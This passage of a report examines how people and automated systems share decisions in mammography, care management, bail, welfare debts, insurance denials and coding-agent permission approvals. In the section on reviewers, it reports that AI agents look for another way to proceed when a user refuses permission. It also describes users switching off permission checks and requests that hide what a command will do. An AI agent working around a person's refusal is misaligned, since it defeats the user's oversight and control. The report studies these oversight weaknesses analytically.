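AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a woman has been screened and sent home. The last two rows of the table come from the trial's final results, published in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues).

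The researchers decided beforehand that AI-supported reading would pass if its interval cancer rate was at most 20% higher than the standard rate. The observed rate was 12% lower, and the results are compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher, so it passed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the 12% drop as a further benefit, but it could easily be chance. There is stronger evidence that AI-supported screening caught a larger share of cancers.

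Several features of this division probably helped. The question was narrow, and the woman, the radiologist and the hospital all wanted the same thing. Biopsies and two years of follow-up later showed who had cancer, so the researchers could count the cancers that everyone had missed. And because a radiologist read every scan, a woman whose score was wrongly low missed the second reading but still got the first.

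The radiologists also often disagreed with the AI, recalling only 38.9% of the women whose scans it had placed in the highest category. Recalling all of them would have added about 400 recalls to the actual 1,110. Only 82 women in the whole AI-supported group later had an interval cancer, so most of the extra recalls would probably have been false alarms.

MASAI can't show which feature mattered most. The radiologists could see the risk scores, and the researchers hoped this would make them more alert on high-risk scans and slower to recall women on low-risk ones. The researchers were deliberately using the kind of influence that causes automation bias elsewhere. Other trials have divided the work differently. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, describes one in which one radiologist working with AI detected cancer about as well as the usual two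 radiologists. AI alone also did about as well, which suggests that detection may not always need a human reader.

The trial used one AI product and one maker's X-ray machines, and nearly all the radiologists were experienced. AI-supported reading found fewer invasive lobular cancers, 31 against 40. The difference may be chance, but it deserves watching because these cancers can be hard to see. The trial was also not designed to show whether radiologists lose skill over years of using AI, a concern that studies of endoscopists have raised. Many Swedish regions have nevertheless begun to use AI in screening, according to Lund University.

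### When cost stood in for need

American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are limited, so software ranks the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they were above the 97th percentile of risk. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

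Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than white patients with the same scores. In a simulation that replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until the gap in health closed, the share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

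The software didn't use race. It was trained to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, and it did this well. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a model that predicts cost accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including poverty, distrust and the way doctors treat Black patients.

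The developers erred before the software scored any patients, by choosing cost rather than need as its target. A reviewer who checked each score against the patient's later bills would have found nothing wrong. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that conventional validity checks would also have approved cost as a reliable measure.

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on the same data in the same way, changing only what each one predicted. When the model predicted total cost, 14.1% of the patients in its highest-risk group were Black. That share was 21.0% when the model predicted costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. All three models did reasonably well at predicting one another's targets, so a developer comparing their overall accuracy might have thought the choice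 of target hardly mattered.

The doctors who made the final enrolment decisions corrected very little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score, 26.9%. The doctors had contextual information from each patient's records, but they considered patients one at a time, which makes it hard to see that a whole group is ranked too low.

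The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Together they tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) used synthetic data released by the original researchers and again found that training on health substantially reduced the gap.

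Predicting health is still a choice, and health is an imperfect target. A condition counts only if somebody has diagnosed it, so patients who rarely see a doctor can look healthier than they are. The sickest patients may also not be the ones a programme would help most. Even with more data, someone would still have to decide whether extra nurses should go to those in the greatest need or to those who would gain the most.

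A 2024 US federal rule bans discrimination through decision-support tools in health programmes that receive federal money. Since May 2025, it has also required hospitals and insurers to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination from tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or certain other traits (HHS Office for Civil Rights, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies*, 2025).

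This duty is poorly suited to the cost problem. The software in the study used age and sex, so the duty would probably cover it, but a hospital checking its inputs for race would find none. The office also suggests auditing tools in real use, which would be more likely to expose a badly chosen target. In 2025, the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* called the government's enforcement intentions "less clear". HHS, the federal health department, said in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the rule's protections against race discrimination, after a court struck down those on gender identity.

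### Guessing what a patient would want

Suppose a man has had a severe stroke and can't communicate, and his doctors need to know whether to keep him on a ventilator. In many countries, doctors try to do what the patient would have chosen, and they usually ask a relative. The relative therefore has to predict what he would have chosen as well as make a decision.

Relatives often wrongly predict what treatment a patient would want. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations and their surrogates, mostly relatives, guessed the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than those assigned by law, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help either.

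Smucker, Houts and colleagues (2000) found that a crude statistical rule, which assumes each patient wants what most patients want, predicted patients' wishes as accurately as the surrogates they had chosen. The rule makes a different kind of mistake, though. If 70% of patients would refuse a ventilator in some situation, a rule that always predicts refusal is right 70% of the time and wrong about every patient who would want one. A surrogate who is right equally often may recognize that a patient's wishes are unusual.

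Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed training a language model on a person's own writing and records to predict their treatment choices. The paper makes an ethical case for the idea but does not test it. A person's emails may contain very little about treatments such as ventilators, and a model that writes in a dying patient's voice could persuade the family more than its evidence justifies.

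Such a predictor would also be harder to test than an AI that reads mammograms. The obvious standard for comparison is the preferences people state while they are well, but people change their minds, and some accept treatments they once expected to refuse. A patient who can no longer communicate cannot confirm or correct the prediction.

Supporters of preference predictors argue that if the aim is to give patients the treatment they would have chosen, doctors should use whatever best predicts that choice. A predictor could also spare relatives some of the guilt of deciding. Critics object that a prediction based on age, sex and religion treats a patient as a member of a group and ignores the patient's own reasons. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin (2018) compared the problem to convicting a defendant on statistics alone. This objection is weaker against a model trained on the patient's own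 words. Relatives, too, sometimes generalise about people of the patient's age.

Patients also care about more than accuracy. Puchalski, Zhong and colleagues (2000) asked seriously ill and elderly patients what should happen if they could no longer decide about resuscitation. In the two groups studied, 71% and 78% wanted their family and doctor to decide, even over their own stated preferences. Using a predictor to overrule these patients' families based on those earlier preferences would go against what the patients asked for.

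Discussing a patient's wishes can matter to families even when it doesn't help them predict those wishes. Ditto, Danks and colleagues (2001) ran a randomised trial with 401 older patients and the people they had chosen to decide for them. Neither written instructions nor a discussion made those people's predictions more accurate. But where the patient had no earlier written instructions, discussion left the pairs feeling more comfortable and better understood.

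A hospital could use a predictor as evidence and still leave the decision with the family. Better still, it could ask patients in advance whom or what they trust. A patient who has no close relatives, or distrusts the ones he has, might reasonably choose the predictor, and his choice would give its prediction an authority that accuracy alone can't.

### Alerts and overrides

Hospitals' prescribing software checks each order for problems such as allergies, drug interactions and doses that are too high for a patient's kidneys. If it finds one, it shows an alert, and the clinician either changes the order or overrides the alert. The software therefore handles the routine cases and leaves every exception to a person.

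Clinicians override most of these alerts. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed earlier research and found override rates between 49% and 96%. A high rate could mean that clinicians are careless or that the alerts are useless, and the rate alone can't show which.

*Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined 157,483 alerts and reviewed a sample of the overrides. Clinicians overrode 52.6% of the alerts, and about 53% of the reviewed overrides were appropriate. At those rates, 1,000 alerts would lead to 526 overrides, about 279 of them appropriate and 247 inappropriate.

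Overrides were appropriate far more often for some kinds of alert than for others. About 92% of overrides of allergy alerts were appropriate, perhaps because patients' records list many old or mild reactions. Clinicians overrode 78% of alerts about kidney function, but only 12% of those overrides were appropriate. Removing the less useful allergy alerts might leave clinicians more attention for the kidney alerts, and would probably achieve more than asking them to be more careful with every alert.

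Inappropriate overrides of medication alerts can harm patients. In an intensive care study, Wong, Amato and colleagues (2018) judged 82% of overrides appropriate. Actual or potential harm from a drug followed about 16 in every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with about 3 in every 100 appropriate ones.

Making alerts harder to override can delay treatment that patients need. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested an alert that almost completely blocked doctors from prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that can make it dangerously strong. Doctors dropped the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the comparison group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because four patients had waited too long for drugs they needed, even though their doctors had good reasons to override the alert.

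False alarms are also common in newer prediction tools. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, whose alerts were wrong about 88% of the time, so a nurse would have to respond to about eight alerts to find one real case. Sending every exception to a clinician works only if the exceptions are few enough to think about and enough of them are real. The same limits apply to a developer who sends every flagged chatbot reply to a nurse. The developer should also check a sample of the nurse's overrides before assuming that they correct the machine's mistakes.

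### Rules about who decides

Some governments now specify which medical decisions software may make. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits insurers' software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent health professional must decide whether a treatment is medically necessary, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The law also bars insurers' AI tools from basing a decision solely on data about groups of patients.

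The ban doesn't mention approvals, so an insurer can apparently still let software approve care. Treating the two differently is reasonable, since a mistaken approval mostly costs the insurer money, while a mistaken denial can leave a patient without treatment. The rule also entitles a patient to have a person consider her case before the insurer refuses care, whether or not that makes the decision more accurate.

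The software can still sort the requests, summarise the records and recommend an answer. A doctor who sees only the requests it declined to approve already has a strong hint to deny them, and some insurers' doctors have reportedly signed off denials in seconds. Putting a doctor in charge of each denial also doesn't correct a bad definition of medical necessity, just as the doctors in the care-management programme didn't correct the choice of cost as the measure.

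Utah has taken a different approach, in which human review decreases as the system treats more patients. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a state-approved pilot that began in October. An AI from Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatment to new patients without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews each decision after it is made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

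This is a sensible place to start because the task is narrow and the drugs are mild. Reducing review makes sense if physicians are there mainly to catch errors, because their checks become less valuable as the system proves reliable. In California, by contrast, software could not take over denials no matter how accurate it proved to be.

The numbers of patients are small for detecting rare mistakes. Suppose the AI makes a harmful mistake with one patient in 200. The chance that it makes none among the first 100 is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%, so a clean record would be weak evidence of safety. A clean record after 500 patients would be much stronger evidence, since the chance of one falls to about 8%, but only if the reviewing physicians would notice the mistake. If a patient doesn't mention that she is pregnant and the AI doesn't ask, the record may look fine to the physicians. Phoning a few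 patients each week would catch some of the mistakes that a review of the records would miss.

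## What have legal technology and automated public decisions shown?

Lawyers, courts and welfare agencies have also divided judgments between people and software for years. In a large lawsuit, each side usually has to hand over the relevant documents, and a company may have millions of emails to search. Lawyers use software to decide which ones to read, a practice called technology-assisted review.

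### Finding the relevant documents

The lawyers begin by labelling some documents as relevant or irrelevant. A classifier learns which words and other features separate the two groups, then ranks the remaining documents by how likely they are to be relevant. The lawyers read those at the top, and their new labels improve the next ranking. They stop when the rest seem unlikely to contain much that is relevant. *Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2015) describes a research competition that simulated this process. A server replaced the lawyers, revealing whether each document was relevant as soon as a program chose it. The aim was to find nearly every relevant document while reviewing as few documents as possible.

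Recall is the share of the relevant documents in a collection that a review finds. Precision is the share of the documents it retrieves that are relevant. Precision is easy to measure because the lawyers have read the retrieved documents, but recall is harder because it also depends on how many relevant documents are among those nobody read.

An elusion test estimates this by sampling the discarded pile. Suppose a company has 500,000 emails. Its lawyers read the 100,000 that the software ranks highest and find 40,000 relevant ones, so precision is 40%. They then read a random sample of 2,399 from the 400,000 they set aside, and 24 turn out to be relevant. Elusion, the share of the discarded pile that is relevant, is therefore about 1%, which means that the review missed about 4,000 relevant emails:

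recall = 40,000 ÷ (40,000 + 4,000) ≈ 91%

Allowing for chance in the sample, recall is probably between 87% and 94%.

A sample of 2,399 documents is traditional in the field because it is large enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls the attachment to this number an "odd fixation". A low elusion figure can also mislead. If the lawyers had found only 4,000 relevant emails, the same 1% elusion would mean they had missed half of all the relevant emails.

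The test also counts every missed document equally, although one might be a lunch invitation and another an admission of fraud. The lawyers can partly correct for this by reading the 24 missed emails and checking whether any matter. But a single decisive email among 400,000 will almost certainly not be in the sample.

*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticizes vendors and commentators for encouraging the idea that only the software needs checking, while keyword searches and human reviewers are exempt. Recall means the same thing whether software or a person reads the documents, so a firm that distrusts the software should run the same recall test on its junior lawyers.

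### Why lawyers kept privilege

Lawyers have usually decided themselves whether a relevant document is privileged, meaning that the client may withhold it because, for example, it asks a lawyer for confidential advice. The decision often requires knowing who wrote the document, who received it and why it was written. An email to a company's lawyer may be about a legal risk or about the office party, and copying in an outsider can destroy the privilege.

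Mistakes about privilege can also do more harm than mistakes about relevance. Missing one relevant email out of 44,000 rarely changes a case, but handing over one privileged email can reveal a party's whole strategy. A court can order the other side to return the email, but can't make them forget what they read. Accuracy is therefore one reason to involve humans. Another is that the privilege belongs to the client, who has the right to decide whether to waive it.

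Language models weaken some of the practical objections to automation. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (2026) looks at a related privilege that lets governments withhold records of internal deliberations. Officials check such documents by hand before publication, which is slow and error-prone. Earlier classifiers could sort sentences but not give useful explanations, while a language model can write out its reasons. The paper also uses a model that runs locally, so officials don't have to send unpublished documents to an outside company.

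That makes it more attractive to have a machine do the first pass and a lawyer or official check the reasons. It is weaker evidence about advice from lawyers, where the answer may depend on relationships that the document doesn't mention. A more accurate model also wouldn't change who holds the privilege.

### Forecasting what a defendant will do

After an arrest in the United States, a judge often has to decide whether the person can go home before trial or must first pay bail. The judge is legally expected to protect the public and make sure the defendant comes back to court. Many courts give the judge a risk score, which automates the forecast of the defendant's behavior and leaves the decision to the judge.

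One widely used score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses the defendant's age and criminal history. It rates the risks of missing a court date and committing a new crime on separate six-level scales, and flags a raised risk of violent crime. A separate formula combines these ratings with local considerations, such as the county's resources and tolerance for risk, and recommends either cash bail or release on a signature.

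That second formula contains a value judgment about how much risk justifies jailing someone whom no court has convicted. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calls a recommendation a "normative mapping" from predictions to actions, and notes that the same prediction is compatible with many recommendations. A 25% chance of a new arrest might lead to a recommendation of cash bail in one county and release in another.

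The forecast also omits what detention does to the defendant. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man in Kentucky who couldn't pay $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Even a few days in jail can make someone lose their job, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty. Detention may harm one defendant much more than another with the same score, for instance if one has a small child at home.

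### The Dane County trial

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that tested whether the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) improved judges' decisions. A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, which in effect randomised whether the judge saw the PSA score. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the defence about the person's job, family and how long they had lived in the area.

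*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. The table uses counts from the paper's longer 2024 version.

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge and PSA both chose release | 510 | 543 |
| Judge and PSA both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
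| PSA recommended cash bail, judge chose release | 195 | 162 |
| PSA recommended release, judge chose cash bail | 89 | 70 |

Judges agreed with the recommendation in about 76% of cases when they saw it, compared with 70% when they didn't. But they imposed cash bail on about a quarter of defendants either way, and seeing the score made no significant difference to how often they were wrong.

Mistakes are hard to measure here because nobody can observe what a person on cash bail would have done if released without it. Random assignment partly solves this. Suppose each group has 1,000 people. Without the score, judges impose cash bail on 250 people, and 150 of those released commit a new crime. With the score, they impose it on 300, and 120 of those released commit a new crime. Apart from chance, both groups contain the same number of people who would offend if released. So with the score, judges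 impose cash bail on 30 more people who would have offended and 20 more who wouldn't have. The researchers can therefore compare the two groups without knowing the total number of mistakes in either.

No defendant in the trial had bail set by the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) score alone, so the researchers could only calculate upper and lower limits on the score's performance. Following the PSA's recommendation every time would have led to more needless cash bail than the judges' decisions did, and this was clear for non-white defendants. Meta's Llama 3 was also harsher than the judges when given the PSA's inputs. That is weak evidence about current models, since Llama 3 dates from 2024 and wasn't given the police officer's account.

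Whether the judges did better overall depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For new crimes, the evidence favours the judges if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who then offends. For violent crimes, the threshold in the 2024 analysis is 0.35. Below these ratios, the data don't show which side did better. More data could narrow this inconclusive range, but couldn't show what the ratio should be.

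The trial's results are interim and come from one county. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the trial's data to simulate judges who respond to scores in different ways, because such differences can distort estimates of a score's effect. A newer trial covers four Utah counties, where judges make the first decision from paper files alone. *Triage Score* (2026) explains that the researchers can see everything the judge saw, which should make it easier to tell what human judgment adds.

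### Changing the recommendation but not the forecast

Between March 2011 and July 2013, Kentucky scored defendants' risk with a checklist of twelve questions, reproduced by McKay. Defendants got 7 points if they were charged while another case was pending, 2 for a history of drug or alcohol abuse, 2 if they had no verified local address for the past year, and 1 if they had no verified means of support. Those 12 points made a defendant "moderate risk", and 2 more for a previous misdemeanour conviction would make the same person "high risk". Three of these 14 points come from being poor or new to the area. Even if such facts predict missed court dates, somebody had to decide that it was fair to count them.

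Judges saw only whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, who made up about 90% of cases. Just before the law, judges released only 32% of these defendants without money bail.

The forecasts were the same before and after the law, so Albright could study the effect of the recommendation. Lenient decisions rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some of the increase may be because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which a few had been ignoring. After allowing for that, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in cases near the border between moderate and high risk.

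The likely explanation is blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is visible, but nobody can see that a person kept in jail would have behaved well. Once the legislature had recommended release, it shared the blame when a release went badly. Kentucky's lawmakers therefore changed the standard judges applied in practice without making the forecast more accurate.

Judges still ignored much of the advice. According to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), following it in every case would have raised the release rate by 37 percentage points, but the rate rose by only 4, from 63% to 67%. The Intercept (2020) reports that releases without bail rose by 13 points at first, but that more than half of this gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. The overall release rate probably rose by less than 13 points because some of the people released without bail could have paid it.

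### Robodebt

The Australian government automated a calculation of past income and billed people for money they didn't owe. The scheme, known as Robodebt, looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits as far back as 2010–11. It ran from 2015 to November 2019 and raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

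Australian welfare payments depend on a person's earnings each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings every two weeks, while the tax office held yearly figures from employers. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes a program that compared the two. A mismatch was a sensible reason to investigate, because some people do report too little.

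Before Robodebt, staff investigated mismatches themselves and could ask employers for payroll records. Services Australia, which now runs the payments, lists a "manual" version among the scheme's early stages. In the later online version, the department mostly stopped making these enquiries and told recipients to explain the mismatch online. If they didn't reply, or accepted the tax office's yearly figure, the program recalculated their benefits as if they had earned the same amount every fortnight over the period the employer had given, often a whole year.

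A hypothetical example shows how this created a debt. A student works full-time for ten fortnights, earns $15,600 and claims no benefits. For the other sixteen fortnights of the tax year, she studies, truthfully reports no income and receives the full benefit. Under a simplified version of the rules, she can earn $400 a fortnight before her benefit falls, and then loses 50 cents of it for each extra dollar she earns.

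- Averaged income: $15,600 ÷ 26 = $600 a fortnight
- Supposed overpayment: ($600 − $400) × 0.5 = $100 a fortnight
- Debt: $100 × 16 fortnights on benefits = $1,600

She owes nothing. Her yearly income and the arithmetic are both correct, so an official who checked the sum would have approved it. The mistake is assuming that she earned the money evenly over the year. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that this assumption was especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. An AI judge could make a similar mistake in the antidepressant case by assuming that the woman takes a typical dose when she never mentions hers.

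The student would have to disprove the government's claim that she owed money, using payslips that might be five years old, from an employer that might have closed. If she had moved house and never saw the letter, the program treated her silence much like an admission. People who were ill, badly organised or afraid of officials were probably the least able to respond.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that the scheme's use of averaging produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the law on calculating income. In the preface to its report, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes calls averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable". The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) records that the government kept it going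 for almost three more years. Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017, thinking at the time that officials "can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

### Germany's rule on full automation

Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may fully automate a decision only if a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment (Lexmea, *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). EU data protection law and the AI Act have separate rules on human involvement.

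An authority has discretion when the law lets it choose what to do, such as whether to close a restaurant that broke hygiene rules or only warn the owner. It has a margin of assessment when the law lets it make the final decision on whether a vague standard applies, as examiners often do when they grade an answer. Calculating a tax bill normally involves neither. The Tax Code has its own provision on automated decisions, and *Germany* (2026) explains that the Code's phrase for "exclusively automated" is meant to cover the same thing as the wording of section 35a.

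The rule keeps people in charge where the legislature has left a choice open, and it is easier to apply than a test of whether a decision is "moral" or "high-stakes". But it assumes that when the law leaves no choice, only facts and arithmetic remain.

Australia's Robodebt scheme suggests that automating a decision can require judgments about fairness even when the decision follows a formula. Whether a welfare recipient had been overpaid depended on a formula, and no official had discretion over the result. But the scheme's designers had to decide how much evidence the government needed before it claimed a debt, who had to produce that evidence, and what to conclude if someone didn't respond. They also had to choose between missing some real overpayments and charging people who owed nothing. Their choices applied to hundreds of thousands of people.

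The German rule would probably have stopped Robodebt as it ran, because no law authorised averaging. Section 24 of the same Act also requires authorities to investigate the facts themselves and to consider important facts a person supplies that an automated procedure would miss. German taxpayers can describe unusual circumstances in a special field on the tax return, which sends the case to an official. A student subject to Robodebt could have used such a field to explain that she worked only in the summer.

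However, a parliament could pass a law that permitted averaging and put the burden of proof on recipients. The calculation would then meet both conditions of section 35a and be just as unfair to the student. A legislature that wants to automate can also remove discretion, for example by replacing "hardship" with a fixed income limit. Decisions become more predictable, but an official can no longer help someone in hardship whose income is over the limit. Even a rule that leaves no discretion can contain words whose application is unclear in some cases, which Hart called open texture. The program has to treat those cases one way or another, and a programmer may pick one without noticing that there was a choice.

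### Human judges are inconsistent too

Defenders of automation reply that human decisions are often arbitrary. In a 1974 study, Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge gave fifty federal judges the same case files and asked what sentence they would impose in each case. In one extortion case, the answers ranged from three years in prison with no fine to twenty years and a $65,000 fine.

Bail judges also show racial bias. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* compared white and Black defendants in Miami and Philadelphia whom judges released but had come close to detaining. The white defendants were 19.8 percentage points more likely to be rearrested before their cases ended. The rates should be about equal if judges applied the same standard to everyone, so the gap implies that Black defendants had to pose a lower risk than white defendants to be released.

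Giving judges a risk score doesn't remove these problems. *Judging Risk*, by Garrett and Monahan, examines why decision-makers often fail to use risk assessments consistently. *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices*, in Criminal Legal News, describes a 2019 study of Kentucky which found that judges were more likely to ignore a recommendation to release a moderate-risk defendant if the defendant was Black. Discretion lets judges consider circumstances such as a sick child at home, but it also allows prejudice to affect their decisions.

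This is a strong argument against treating human review as a safeguard in itself, but a weaker one for full automation, because a program can be consistently wrong. Robodebt applied the same assumption to everyone, which left people with steady jobs largely unaffected but produced false debts for those with irregular work. The unreliability of judges in general also doesn't show that a particular score is better. In Dane County, following the PSA alone would have led to more needless cash bail than the judges imposed.

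Inconsistent decisions are a good reason to decide the shared parts of a standard publicly, as Kentucky's legislature did when it specified which risk levels should normally lead to release. A court can then ask judges to explain any departure from the recommendation, and compare departures by race and by judge. The Kentucky researchers could detect unequal treatment partly because every defendant had a risk label that didn't depend on which judge heard the case.

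## Does the part left to a person remain a real judgment?

Most of the arrangements described so far leave someone with a decision, even if it is only whether to click "approve". That decision is a real judgment if the person would have answered differently had the machine been wrong. Frequent agreement with the machine doesn't show whether they would have. A nurse who upholds 97 of an AI judge's 100 verdicts may have read every conversation carefully and found three mistakes, or she may have glanced at each one and objected to the three that looked odd.

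### How a judgment becomes a formality

Automation bias affects specialists as well as lay raters. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists graded 82% correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45% when it was wrong.

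People are also worse at finding things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for a tool among pictures of other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. As an AI system makes fewer mistakes, its reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of them.

Even a conscientious reviewer is limited by the time she has. A nurse with 400 chatbot conversations to check in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each. That may be enough to see whether the chatbot's reply mentions a doctor, but not to read the twenty earlier messages that suggest mania.

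Many reviewers work from a summary instead of the case itself. Suppose an AI judge reports that a woman with a stable mood asked about stopping her antidepressant, and that the chatbot supported her choice and warned her about withdrawal. The report is accurate, but it leaves out the chatbot's sentence that steered her away from her doctor. A nurse who saw only the report would reasonably approve the reply, and reading more slowly wouldn't reveal the omission.

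A reviewer may also spot a mistake but lack the authority to correct it. Her manager might require her to justify every rejection in writing, but not her approvals. Or the system may continue despite her rejection. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that AI agents look for another way to proceed when a user refuses permission. This is often useful, but if the user objected to the whole plan, refusing one command may not stop it.

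### Insurance denials at 1.2 seconds each

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, used software to compare the code for each test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which the company considered it necessary. According to former employees, company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Internal records showed that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

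That is about 100 hours of work in total. At five minutes each, the same denials would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full-time for the two months.

In one case, Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. The second doctor had apparently applied much the same rule as the software, so the internal appeal did not correct the error. An independent reviewer overruled the company seven months after the test. Few patients reach an outside reviewer, and Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal.

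Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a statement, Cigna (2023) said that the process used simple matching software, not AI, for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that it paid the vast majority of these claims automatically. It said that the denials made up less than 1% of all its claims, that they came after treatment, so nobody went without care, and that most patients owed nothing extra.

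These points limit the harm the process could have done, but they don't explain what a doctor could judge in 1.2 seconds. If matching codes is a good enough reason to refuse a cheap test, an insurer could argue that software should refuse it openly and doctors should spend their time on appeals. By ProPublica's account, the doctors' signatures instead made automated refusals look like medical opinions.

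### Approving a coding agent's requests

Developers who use AI agents approve actions in a similar way, though they chose the tool and suffer from its mistakes themselves. Claude Code's users approved 97% of its permission requests, as the first section described, but rejected 39% of the plans it presented, according to Anthropic. The gap suggests that people object more readily when a question is large enough to be worth thinking about, though plans probably also need changing more often than single commands, and rejecting a plan can be a way of asking for revisions.

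Many users turn off some or all of the requests. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had switched them off at some point or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making an automated check the default, so it had a reason to stress the weaknesses of manual approval.

The Decoder, reporting on earlier Anthropic data, found that new users let the agent approve everything in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But the rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to 9%, so experienced users aren't simply paying less attention. They may have stopped checking each step in order to watch the task as a whole, which could be better oversight, or they may be stepping in only after something has visibly gone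 wrong.

Part of the problem is that a request for approval can leave out what the user needs to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents that handle users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request displayed a command but not what it would do to the files. For instance, a user who approves a command that runs a setup script authorises whatever the script contains, which the command doesn't show.

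*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often give users who want fewer interruptions only one alternative, an AI reviewer over which they have little or no control.

Developers also rely on shortcuts when they review finished work. Those studied in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) skimmed the work, took the agent's plan as a guide to what it had done, and treated passing tests as evidence that the code was correct. The paper defends these habits as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair for routine work, but tests miss problems that nobody thought to test for.

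### Skill loss among endoscopists

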